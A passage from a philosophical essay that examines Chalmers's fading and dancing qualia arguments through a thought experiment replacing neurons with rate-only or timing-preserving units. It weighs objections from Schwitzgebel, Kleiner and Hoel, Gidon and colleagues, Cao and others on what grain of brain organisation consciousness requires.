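The flip also disturbs the spike counts in the window in which it happens. Suppose that a neuron would fire once in that window, at a random moment, and that its rate-only counterpart also fires once, at another random moment. The surgeon switches from the timing-preserving circuit to the rate-only one a fraction p of the way through. If the first circuit's spike comes before the flip and the second's comes after it, the rest of the brain receives both. If the order is reversed, it receives neither. Each of these has a probability of p(1 − p), so the chance of a wrong count is

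2p(1 − p)

The chance that a flip adds or removes a spike for a given neuron is one half if the flip comes in the middle of the window, and one third on average. Extra and missing spikes cancel across many neurons, unless the neurons tend to fire together. If they all fire 20 milliseconds into the window and the surgeon flips the switch at 50, half of the rate-only units will send a second spike, so the patch sends 50 per cent too many spikes. If the neurons would all have fired at 80 milliseconds, half of the spikes go missing.

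Even if the surgeon flipped the switch only at the boundaries between windows, units that send each window's count in the next window would still cause errors. Switching to the rate-only circuit would make the brain receive one window's spikes twice, and switching back would make it miss a window's spikes.

If we flipped between the circuits faster than T, we would learn little about rate-only units from the patient's reaction, because the output would preserve neither spike timing nor each neuron's rate. With a flip every 10 milliseconds, each window contains five stretches from each circuit. If a neuron fires n times in a window, the brain receives n spikes on average, with a variance of n/2. When n is 1, the count is wrong half the time. Volleys that fall in a timing-preserving stretch get through whole, and the rest are lost. Each stretch should therefore last several seconds.

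Flipping back does not immediately restore the original state either. While the rate-only circuit drives the brain, the timing-preserving circuit receives feedback from a brain that is already behaving differently, so when it takes over again, it may be in a state the intact brain would never have produced.

### Three possible results

The patient might notice a change and say so. The surgeon would then need to check that the patient had noticed the difference between the circuits and not the flip itself. To do this, the surgeon could also flip between two timing-preserving circuits and between two rate-only ones. If the patient reported a change only when the type of circuit changed, scrambled timing would be affecting their judgement.

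This result would agree with Chalmers's premise that a rational, attentive person notices a large change in experience. It would also involve no unnoticed change, which is what his argument objects to. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers interprets Crick and Koch's 40 Hz oscillations as one possible way to make information available to working memory, and so to report. A T of 100 milliseconds would remove all of a unit's locking to that rhythm. On Chalmers's interpretation, the patient could lose both the experience and the ability to report it, because both depend on the same mechanism. The result would therefore not establish whether timing is part of experience or a means of producing it.

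Alternatively, the patient's performance might change without the patient noticing. For example, they might confuse similar reds slightly more often. The switch is good for detecting this because the surgeon can switch between the circuits in random order within a session, so practice and fatigue affect both equally. Small drops would still take many trials to detect.

An unnoticed shift of this kind is only weak evidence against Chalmers's premise, because the change in experience may have been small too. Anyone who claimed that the red had nearly vanished would have to explain why the patient could still tell reds apart almost as well as before.

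In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), Schwitzgebel argues that people miss larger changes than Chalmers's premise suggests. He cites an experiment in which someone fails to notice that, after a brief interruption, they are talking to a different person. A commenter replied that people could in principle have noticed such changes, whereas Chalmers's patient could not. By that standard, the patient whose performance shifts is more like the person in the conversation. The difference between the circuits already affects what the patient does, so with feedback the patient might learn to detect it, as rats learned to use timing differences of a few milliseconds. Missing a change that one could learn to notice is much less strange than what Chalmers describes.

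If nothing measurable changes, Chalmers's argument applies almost in full. Someone who believes that timing is a constituent of experience must then say that the red in the middle of the patient's view alternates between vivid and faint, and that the patient never notices, even with full attention on it. Schwitzgebel's objection that introspection receives the same signals from either circuit is weaker here, because the difference in timing reaches every cell the patch connects to. If the patient still can't notice the difference, the rest of the brain must not be using it to form judgements. The theorist would have to accept that introspection can't detect this part of experience even in an ordinary brain.

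Mogensen mentions evidence that conscious experience may normally come in discrete frames, with gaps that nobody notices. He explains that such gaps would go unnoticed because nobody is conscious during them, whereas a patient with one altered patch is conscious throughout. The evidence therefore doesn't make unnoticed dancing more plausible. This explanation would apply only if the surgeon scrambled so much of the brain that experience stopped.

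### Is experience dancing all the time?

Chalmers adds that if dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time. A neuron's molecules change constantly while the neuron goes on doing the same job. Natural selection tends to preserve that job, but not the other physical details. If experience depended on those details, it would keep changing, and people could not rule this out by saying that they would have noticed.

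Spike times also vary constantly. Suppose a theory implies that experience changes noticeably whenever spikes shift by more than some threshold in milliseconds. The table shows the share of spikes that would shift by more than that threshold between two presentations of the same input, if each neuron's spike times have Gaussian scatter. A standard deviation of 1.5 milliseconds is typical of the cortical neurons that Mainen and Sejnowski tested with fluctuating input. The 5-millisecond column allows for noisier cells and synapses.

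| Shift that changes experience | Spikes affected, scatter of 1.5 ms | Spikes affected, scatter of 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 64% | 89% |
| 5 ms | 2% | 48% |
| 10 ms | 0.0002% | 16% |
| 20 ms | almost none | 0.5% |

A theory on which every millisecond matters therefore implies that people should constantly notice their experience changing, and they don't. A theory with a tolerance of 20 milliseconds avoids this implication. With a natural scatter of 1.5 milliseconds, a spike moves by about 1.7 milliseconds on average between presentations. Redrawing spikes within 5-millisecond windows moves them by about the same amount, so it would be hard to claim that units with a T of 5 milliseconds noticeably alter experience but natural variation does not. With a T of 100 milliseconds, the average displacement is 33 milliseconds, about twenty times as large, and the claim is easier to defend.

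These figures come from cells that received the same input twice, which rarely happens in a living brain. Someone who stares at the apple for ten seconds sees a steady red, although the exact pattern of spikes in their visual cortex is unlikely to repeat from one second to the next. If the brain is chaotic, a spike in one second may have no counterpart in the next. A plausible theory therefore can't tie the red to particular spikes at particular times, even with a generous tolerance. It has to use something steadier, such as how strongly neurons synchronise. Natural variation reduces synchrony too, but across many thousands of neurons the loss is nearly constant from moment to moment. A scatter of 1.5 milliseconds, for example, removes about 7 per cent of a neuron's locking to a 40 Hz rhythm.

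Chalmers's argument thus limits how precise a timing requirement can plausibly be, but it does not count against requirements of tens of milliseconds or theories based on the overall degree of synchrony. The limit also depends on the brain area. Some neurons in the early stages of hearing time their spikes to within a fraction of a millisecond, so a theory could require more precision there than in the visual cortex. Only timing variation from a neuron's own noise should count towards the limit, because a spike that moves when the person's attention shifts reflects a functional change, and experience may well change with it.

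An opponent could accept that experience changes constantly without anyone noticing. Chalmers compares this to the sceptical hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago, which we can't disprove but have no reason to believe. The comparison seems fair for a theory on which every millisecond of spike timing matters to experience, unless the theory also holds that a one-millisecond shift changes experience too little to notice.

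### Does anyone experience the change?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, agree that it would be very implausible for someone to have dancing qualia and not notice. But they deny that the switch produces such a person. They call the patient CarboBob when the neural circuit is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so experience changes between the two systems, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change. Chalmers needs the newly connected system to experience one, and they argue that he assumes this without giving a reason.

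Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that the gap cannot be closed. They suggest that remembering a colour means reconstructing the experience with some of the same mechanisms that produced it. SiliBob would use the silicon cortex to remember the apple, so he would remember it as blue and find that it matched what he now sees. They then imagine a switch that instantly replaces the whole brain and destroys the old one. The new brain would be the same even if the old one had never existed, so its owner would have no access to the old one's experiences. They think the small switch should be treated the same way.

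The whole-brain version exceeds the limit that Chalmers set on the size of the replaced part so that the patient would remain the same person. People who lose a small part of the visual cortex in a stroke remain the same people, and it would be odd if swapping such a part created someone new. Van Heuveln and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the notion of an "individual" is too unclear to settle the matter. Their reply may be right for a whole brain, but it is less convincing for a small patch.

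The argument about memory is harder to answer because it applies even if there is only one person. The best response is to remove the need for memory. In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, Hawthorne describes Twin Fred, whose right visual field alternates between red and blue while the left stays red. Twin Fred compares the two sides while they differ and judges them to be the same. Hawthorne uses the case to criticise a theory of how concepts of experience refer, and doubts that the case is possible, but it also answers the memory objection. A surgeon could create such a case by fitting the switch in only one hemisphere, since each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field. If the patient looked at the centre of a plain red screen and half of it lost its vividness, there would be a difference to notice at that moment.

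Rate-only units also weaken a third argument from van Heuveln and colleagues. They say that the newly connected system is in the same physical state as if it had always been connected, so it can no more experience a change than a system that was never switched. That is reasonable for functional isomorphs. But right after a switch to the rate-only circuit, cells elsewhere in the brain are still in states that the well-timed spikes produced. If the rate-only circuit had always been connected, those cells would have been firing at different rates. The brain therefore carries a physical trace of the earlier condition, which could support an experience of change while it lasted.

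### Circuits that drift apart by chance

Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, argues that a patient might notice the switch even if both circuits were perfect isomorphs. If the brain has genuine randomness, two circuits with the same organisation and the same inputs can soon reach different states. Alternating between circuits A and B would then produce an output, ABAB, that neither could produce alone. He compares this with running a random video-making program twice from the same starting point. Each video looks normal, but a video that alternates between their frames may look obviously wrong.

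Aides concedes that the noise people see with their eyes closed and the ringing of tinnitus already seem rather like such a mixture without appearing wrong. He concludes only that we can't rule out the subject noticing.

Chalmers could give two good replies. The surgeon could make the silicon circuit copy the random events in the neural one, so that their states never diverged. Or the surgeon could flip the switch rarely and compare the results with flips between two circuits of the same material. A patient who noticed both kinds of flip equally would be detecting the jump from one circuit's state to the other's, which is different from noticing that red has become blue.

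The copying reply is not available for rate-only units because the two circuits send different spike times by design. If the surgeon made the times match, the second circuit would preserve timing as well as rate. The mixture that Aides describes as possible is certain to occur when the switch flips several times within a window. The comparison with flips between two circuits of the same kind still works if each stretch is much longer than T.

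### Speed, small differences and attention

Chalmers leaves a few exceptions to his argument, and three of them bear on timing. One concerns circuits that run much faster or slower than the brain. Such a circuit can't simply take over from a neural one, so the switch doesn't rule out that a change of speed would invert qualia, though Chalmers finds that possibility arbitrary. Rate-only circuits don't fall under this exception, because they run at the brain's own speed and the surgeon can install them. It would also be less arbitrary for scrambling to affect qualia, since it destroys relative timing.

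The argument also allows for very mild inversions. Two similar dark reds might have nine shades between them, so close that nobody could tell neighbouring ones apart, and it would be no surprise if a flip between neighbours went unnoticed. With rate-only units, the surgeon can make the difference as small as desired by choosing two close values of T. Units keep about 57 per cent of their locking to a 40 Hz rhythm when T is 10 milliseconds, about 50 per cent when it is 11, and about 5 per cent when it is 20. If the subject didn't notice a flip between 10 and 11, that would be little evidence against a synchrony theory, but not noticing a flip between 10 and 20 would be harder to explain on that theory.

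Finally, the argument does not exclude inversions at the unattended edge of the visual field. Chalmers thinks it would be unsatisfying if experience depended on organisation alone when someone attended to it and on other details when they did not. A synchrony theorist can give a principled reason for the opposite pattern, in which spike timing matters more where someone is attending. Crick and Koch originally proposed that attention makes the neurons that respond to an object fire together. Scrambling would then do most damage where the patient was attending and little at the edges, where there was less synchrony to lose. This theorist therefore can't easily use inattention to explain why a patient missed the change.

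### Why fading may be the stronger argument

Chalmers originally found dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading ones, because the change is sudden and happens before the subject's eyes. Mogensen does not explain why Chalmers later preferred the fading qualia argument.

The objections above suggest why someone might prefer the fading argument, which only requires a patient partway through replacement to be wrong about a present experience. The dancing argument also requires that the same person exist before and after the switch, that this person be able to compare the two experiences, and that the switch cause no disturbance. Hawthorne's divided visual field avoids the comparison across time, but the patient's mistake is then about a present experience, as in the fading argument. Rate-only units make the dancing argument harder to defend because switching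 to them disturbs the brain. Even so, a surgeon measuring the effects of scrambling would learn more from the switch than from a long series of replacements, because the patient could compare the two conditions within seconds.

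## Whether replacement arguments can show which grain consciousness requires

If the fading and dancing qualia arguments work, they show that matching a person's organisation at a grain fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions is enough to match the person's experience. Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism, because it holds that organisation determines experience but experience need not be identical to organisation.

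Replacement arguments can show that a level of detail is enough for consciousness, but not that it is required. A copy that matched the brain neuron by neuron might keep the person's experience, but a cruder copy might keep it too. The arguments can therefore put an upper limit on how much detail consciousness requires, but not a lower one.

| What the replacement preserves | Behavioural dispositions | What the arguments imply about experience |
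|---|---|---|
| Organisation at a grain that fixes dispositions | Same | Same |
| Only coarser features, which do not fix dispositions | Usually changed | Nothing (it may be the same, different or gone) |
| Dispositions, but through a different organisation | Same | Nothing |
| The brain's activity on one occasion, without its organisation | Changed, even if behaviour on that occasion is the same | Nothing |

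A rate-only patient whose hearing and speech have changed belongs in the second row. These changes don't show that the patient has lost consciousness. Someone who has received a muscle relaxant can't speak or move, but may be wide awake.

Changed behaviour can still be evidence about experience. If the patient says after the operation that voices sound strange, the most likely explanation is that they do. But this conclusion depends on trusting the report, not on Chalmers's arguments. If experience depended on a detail too fine to affect behaviour, changing that detail would change the experience, but the patient would say the same things as before, so no replacement experiment could reveal the difference. Chalmers rejects this possibility as implausible because it would make rational people badly wrong about their own experience.

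### Why behaviour does not pick out one grain

Many grains meet Chalmers's behavioural standard. If a description in terms of neurons fixes behavioural dispositions, so does any finer description that includes all the same information.

On the coarsest description that qualifies, "the same organisation" means no more than "the same behaviour". A system without randomness has exactly one such description, which puts two internal states in the same group if they would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs came next. Any given input takes two states in one group to states that again share a group, since otherwise some later input would produce different outputs and the original two would not have been grouped together. The groups therefore follow rules of their own. This description has only one component, the whole person, and each of its states is just a complete set of behavioural dispositions.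 Chalmers must want more than this, since his reply to Searle relies on what the individual neurons and chips are doing, but his standard doesn't determine how much more.

The grain required also depends on which behaviour counts. Spike counts over a tenth of a second may be enough to determine whether a mouse reports a weak signal in its visual cortex, but determining whether a person can tell where a low tone comes from requires spike times to within a fraction of a millisecond. Researchers also disagree about when two performances are the same. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, treats the exact timing of reports as irrelevant to testing a theory of consciousness. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, counts speed as part of behaviour, because many mental states depend on responding quickly and keeping in step with the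 environment. A rate-only patient who said the right words in a halting rhythm would behave the same by Hoel's standard but differently by Cao's.

Experimenters must also choose how long to compare the replacement with the original. Cao notes that changes in a unit's own state affect how it responds later, so its full input-output profile includes those changes. She allows that someone who wanted to copy only a few hundred milliseconds of brain function might ignore plasticity, though some forms of self-modification, such as adaptation to a steady stimulus, may matter even then. A rate-only unit might match the original during one conversation but not over a year of language lessons, because scrambled timing alters how synapses change.

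Finally, we have to decide how much error to tolerate. The brain is too noisy for an exact match, but once we allow any tolerance, there is no longer a single coarsest description. Suppose that accuracies within one percentage point of each other count as the same. Then 80 per cent matches 79, and 79 matches 78, but 80 does not match 78. A description could group 79 with either neighbour but not with both, and nothing about the behaviour favours one grouping over the other. Small errors also add up along a replacement series. If each of 100 replacements lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, every system counts as the same as the next, but the last is 20 points worse than the first. If two systems have only approximately the same dispositions, we could expect at most that they have approximately the same experience.

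### Whether firing rates are an organisation at all

A list of firing rates gives the components and states of a functional organisation, but rules connecting those states exist only if earlier rates are enough to determine later ones. A cell that fires for 40 simultaneous spikes but not for 40 scattered ones breaks this condition, because its input rate can be the same in both cases. Similarly, the rules of chess can't be stated in terms of how often each piece moves.

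If rates are not closed, there is no organisation at the grain of firing rates for a rate-only brain to share with the original. The two brains have only a set of measurements in common at that grain, so the principle of organisational invariance does not apply, whether or not behaviour is preserved.

Rates might also be closed in each brain, but under different rules. Suppose a certain rate always comes with volleys in the intact brain and never does in the rate-only brain. That rate may then reliably make a receiving cell fire in the intact brain and reliably leave it silent in the rate-only brain. The two brains would then have different organisations at the level of rates.

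The cruder local unit comes closest to avoiding both problems, because the surgeon gives it a rule stated in firing rates. But the original neuron followed that rule only as long as each rate came with its usual spike timing. Dependency relations have to cover all of a system's possible states, including those a new drug or a seizure might produce. The neuron and the unit could respond differently in such a state, so the two brains share an organisation only under the conditions in which the surgeon made the recordings.

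Closure is a useful addition to Chalmers's standard because it rules out descriptions that can predict behaviour only with the help of details they leave out. It still doesn't select a single grain, because a description with a rate window T of 2 milliseconds and a description of every ion channel might both be closed, or nearly so. Integrated information theory does select a single grain, but it does so by comparing causal power, without reference to behaviour.

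### Lookup tables and the substitution argument

Behaviour is weak evidence about which grain consciousness requires, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An extreme example is a lookup table, which stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. Even a table covering only 100-character messages typed in a 30-character alphabet would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If someone could build a table for a whole human life, it would have all the person's behavioural dispositions, but nothing inside it would correspond to a neuron, a firing rate or a spike time, and most people doubt that it would be conscious.

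Organisational invariance doesn't imply that a lookup table replacing the whole brain would be conscious, unless we accept the one-component description. But a series of replacements can end in such a table. Suppose the surgeon first replaces one neuron with a small table that lists its output for each history of input spikes. This table is a timing-preserving unit like any other. The next table replaces two neurons, and later ones replace the whole colour area of the visual cortex and eventually the whole brain. At every stage, any remaining neurons receive the same spikes they would have received without the replacement.

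When a single table replaces the colour area, the patient is no longer an isomorph at the neural grain, because the table lacks that area's internal organisation. But the neurons that form judgements still work as before, so the patient still judges that the uniforms are bright red. If the red has faded, the patient is wrong in the way that Chalmers found implausible in Joe's case. His reasoning therefore supports the claim that colour experience survives replacement by a table almost as strongly as it supports the same claim about chips. Near the end of the series, the table takes over judgement as well, and one could reply that nobody is left to be mistaken. The argument gives no reason to stop at any particular point between the single neuron and the whole brain. Anyone who thinks that the chips would be conscious and the complete table would not needs some other reason to think that consciousness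 requires separate parts.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, give a general argument about systems that behave alike and differ inside. An experimenter collects a set of data, o, from a person or machine. A theory of consciousness uses the part of the data about the system's inner workings to predict which experiences it might be having, pred(o). The experimenter uses the part about reports and other behaviour to infer what the experience is, inf(o). The theory fails a test if

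inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. A substitution exchanges the system for another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience. The theory must then be wrong about at least one of the two systems, unless the reports are misleading. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data and reports can vary independently, such a substitution exists for every possible report, so either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

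A rate-only brain with repaired behaviour would be a substitution for a synchrony theory, because the theory's prediction would change while the patient's report stayed the same. Before the operation, the patient reports seeing a vivid red, and the theory predicts that experience. Afterwards, the patient gives the same report, but the theory predicts a faint experience of red or none.

The problem does not arise for most scientific quantities. Kleiner and Hoel compare experience with temperature. A physicist can predict the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules and then check the prediction with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. On the usual assumptions of neuroscience, no instrument responds to experience itself, because the brain's physical state determines both the internal data and the reports.

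A theory can avoid substitutions by tying experience to behaviour, but then no experiment can count against it. If a theory defined the vividness of a colour as whatever rating the patient would give it, the prediction and the report could never differ. Kleiner and Hoel think that a workable theory needs internal data and reports to depend on each other, but only partly. They know of no current theory that meets this condition. Synchrony seems to meet it in ordinary brains, since removing it usually changes what people do, but it no longer does if a surgeon can repair the behaviour.

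A synchrony theorist could answer that the repaired patient's reports are poor evidence. Kleiner and Hoel discuss a similar proposal, to trust reports only from humans, and object that it would make the behaviour of octopuses and other animals worthless as evidence. That is a good objection to restricting the evidence to one species, but it doesn't affect a narrower rule that discounts reports from systems engineered to give them. This rule would discount reports from a lookup table or the repaired patient, while still allowing octopus behaviour as evidence. The theory survives under this rule, but the patient's reports can't count for or against it.

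Ganesh (2020) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that whether a substitution exists depends on the grain at which a theory describes the system. His example is a tollbooth circuit that goes through eight states in order. Two versions of the circuit, one with feedback and one without, use different binary codes for the same states, so that 100 in one has the role of 111 in the other. A theory based on the codes or the wiring can make different predictions about the two circuits, but a theory based only on the roles makes the same prediction about both, so under that theory exchanging them is not a substitution.

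The reply works for theories stated at that level, but the level is close to the one-component description, on which organisation amounts to behaviour. Hoel uses a similar point against functionalist theories in general. Any behaviour that a computer could produce has a shortest program that produces it. A theory that treats a person's actual program differently from the shortest one is open to substitution. If a theory treats all programs with that behaviour alike, its predictions depend only on the behaviour, so it can't be tested.

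Hoel proposes basing consciousness on continual learning, because a fixed network or table can't replace a system that keeps changing. This amounts to choosing a longer time horizon, and it would exclude rate-only units that learned differently from neurons. A table with an entry for every possible lifetime of inputs would still reproduce a learner's outputs, though it would be far larger.

Substitution arguments do not work against organisational invariance, because the principle makes no prediction about two systems with different organisations. For the same reason, it is not yet a theory of consciousness. Chalmers says that it leaves open which kinds of organisation give rise to experience.

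### Replaying every spike

A lookup table keeps a brain's behaviour and discards its activity. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe a case that keeps the activity and discards the interactions that normally produce it. They imagine recording every spike in a participant's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then change the brain in three steps:

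1. A controller forces each neuron's voltage to follow the recording, overriding all its inputs. Every neuron fires at exactly the same moments as before, and the participant presses the button, but no neuron now causes another to fire.
2. Light blocks the synapses, so the neurons are disconnected. The controller keeps them firing as before.
3. Surgeons remove the visual cortex and keep it alive elsewhere, and the controller replays its spikes there.

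Gidon and colleagues ask when, if ever, the participant stops seeing green. Anyone who thinks that spikes cause experience has no obvious reason to say that she stops at any step, and would have to accept that a brain scattered around a room could be conscious. Gidon and colleagues think that neither Crick and Koch's theory nor global workspace theory rules this out. Integrated information theory implies that she loses consciousness at the first step, because the neurons no longer affect one another. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field imply that her experience may change only at the third step.

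The first step is the opposite of installing local rate-only units, which still respond to one another but get the timing wrong. During the replay, the neurons fire with perfect timing but respond to nothing. A yoked unit is like a replayed neuron, except that it reproduces only a rate.

| | Neurons or units respond to one another | An outside source sets their activity |
|---|---|---|
| Spike times preserved | Timing-preserving units | Replay |
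| Only rates preserved | Local rate-only units | Yoked rate-only units |

Chalmers's principle applies to the units in the top left of the table, and to those in the bottom left only if rates form a closed level that fixes behaviour. It applies to neither case on the right. The replayed participant behaves normally on this occasion but has lost her normal dispositions. If the light turned red halfway through, she would still press the button for green.

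One could run a fading argument by introducing the replay one neuron at a time. Each neuron the controller takes over fires exactly when it would have fired anyway, so every spike in the brain stays the same throughout the series, but the participant's dispositions disappear along the way. If judging that the light is green partly consists in being disposed to judge otherwise when it is red, her judgements may fade along with her experience, leaving no implausible mismatch between them. If a judgement consists only in the activity that actually occurs, her brain has no more room for new beliefs than Joe's, and the argument implies that she still sees green. The verdict therefore depends on whether merely possible activity matters, and Chalmers's definition of organisation implies that it does.

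Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual prostheses might provide evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex can already make blind people see spots of light. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, adding electrodes should make vision worse once the device controls a large enough area. That result would be direct evidence that experience requires something beyond the spikes, but only if patients could report the loss through neurons the device did not control.

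Muniz, in *Spike-Pattern Sufficiency for Manifest Consciousness*, accepts that replaying the spikes would be enough for experience, but considers only experience that can affect behaviour. Muniz argues that conscious states help to cause behaviour, including reports, and that everything in the brain that affects behaviour does so by changing which neurons spike and when. Muniz concludes that the pattern of spikes leading up to an action is sufficient for any experience that could affect that action.

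The premises support only the weaker claim that if a difference in experience changes a person's behaviour, it must do so by changing some spikes. It doesn't follow that whenever the spikes are the same, the experience is too, because the same effect can have different causes. A shoe normally makes a shoeprint, but a carved stamp can make an identical one. In an ordinary brain, seeing green might help to cause the spikes, while in the replay the controller causes them all.

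The reasoning also seems to prove too much. Muniz supports the second premise by observing that all behaviour passes through the motor neurons. But if fixing the spikes lets us ignore whatever causes them, then fixing the motor neurons' spikes lets us ignore the spikes in the cortex. Correctly timed spikes in the motor neurons would then be enough for experience, even if a lookup table had produced them.

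Muniz does not say whether experience depends on firing rates, synchrony or exact spike times, or how much error the pattern can tolerate. Muniz's firm prediction is that experience will stay the same if no spike moves by more than about 0.15 milliseconds, the finest precision that experimenters have found in any nervous system (in insects). A rate-only unit with a T of 50 milliseconds moves spikes by an average of 17 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as far. Even a timing-preserving unit in the cortex, which may be off by a millisecond or two, exceeds that limit.

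So the prediction doesn't cover either kind of unit. Muniz expects the real tolerance to be much larger and mentions a memory prosthesis that improved people's recall even though it represented the activity of groups of neurons in 50-millisecond bins. This is encouraging for rate-only units in the hippocampus. But the device assisted a brain that was otherwise working normally. Muniz also notes that researchers studying such devices have not systematically asked patients about their experience.

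### Whether any level above chemistry is detailed enough

Cao would object to both kinds of unit for another reason. A neuron does much more than send spikes, since it also releases and responds to substances such as nitric oxide, exchanges signals with glia, and alters its own structure. The working unit may sometimes be a single dendrite rather than the whole neuron, because a dendrite can produce local spikes that rarely reach the cell body. Cao doubts that any other material could perform all these functions at once, because the brain's metabolism and its signalling evolved together. On her account, a silicon unit that preserves spike timing gets only one of the neuron's outputs right, and a unit that preserves only firing rates gets none of them right.

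Cao notes that this is compatible with organisational invariance, which would have no silicon brains to apply to. She uses the same reasoning to dismiss Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies. She thinks philosophers are wrong to credit Blockhead with the right organisation, because the laws of nature would not allow anything built that way to have it.

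Cao is more optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functional properties matter there. A replacement that preserves only firing rates might therefore be enough for a task such as detecting a weak signal. Her argument is strong evidence that a complete functional copy of a brain would need a great deal of detail. It does not establish that experience needs all of that detail, because a process can be part of a neuron's function without affecting what the person feels.

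Parra (2025), in *It’s time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, draws a stronger conclusion from similar facts, rejecting the idea that consciousness is independent of its material. He treats speed as part of function, citing a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do so. In a comment on the post, Mitchell Porter replies that extra processes inside neurons show only that a simulation needs a finer grain, and don't refute a computational view of the mind. Likewise, if scrambling spike timing changes what a brain does, a functionalist can add timing to the description and keep the principle.

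*Is the mind a program?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that this process of adding detail would stop at a convenient level. According to the post, a program that reproduced a person's experience would need a description of the brain that is simple enough to run on a computer on Earth, unaffected by the details it leaves out, and complete enough to encode everything about the experience. The author argues that no such description exists. Engineers separate software from hardware so that different machines can run the same program, but a brain only has to run one mind, and evolution tends to build new functions out of whatever is already there.

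The post's main example, taken from Cao, is ATP, the molecule that powers cells. ATP carries signals between glial cells, and it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes mammals sleepy. Cells also use it to make cyclic AMP, which can change a neuron's response to the next stimulus in less than a second. A description without ATP might fail to predict spikes, but one that included it would also need to include whatever affects ATP.

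By these criteria, a rate description does well on simplicity and badly on closure. The author grants that closure comes in degrees, and a commenter distinguishes descriptions that are 99.9 per cent closed from those that are only about 95 per cent closed. Suppose that a description is updated every 100 milliseconds, that these figures are its chances of predicting the next state correctly, and that nothing corrects its errors. A 95 per cent closed description is then more likely than not to have gone wrong within 1.4 seconds, and a 99.9 per cent closed one within about 69 seconds.

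But a living brain does correct many errors. Its molecules are always fluctuating, and an animal whose behaviour changed with every fluctuation would not survive for long, so evolution would tend to favour behaviour that is insensitive to fine detail. Another commenter suggests that leaving out ATP might simply remove a source of noise. The post makes a good case that no coarse description is perfectly closed, but a less convincing one that none is closed enough. This is especially so under the standard one commenter proposes, that the resulting person should differ from the original no more than the original would after a bad night's sleep. A rate-only patient with a T of 50 milliseconds would probably fall well short of that standard, since tired people can still tell where a low sound is coming from.

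Chalmers's standard ties the required level to what the person is disposed to do, so it gives more definite answers about particular details than Cao's view or the post's. A surgeon would have to reproduce the effects of ATP, or the timing of spikes, only if those dispositions depended on them. But replacements that changed a patient's dispositions might still leave their experience of red the same.
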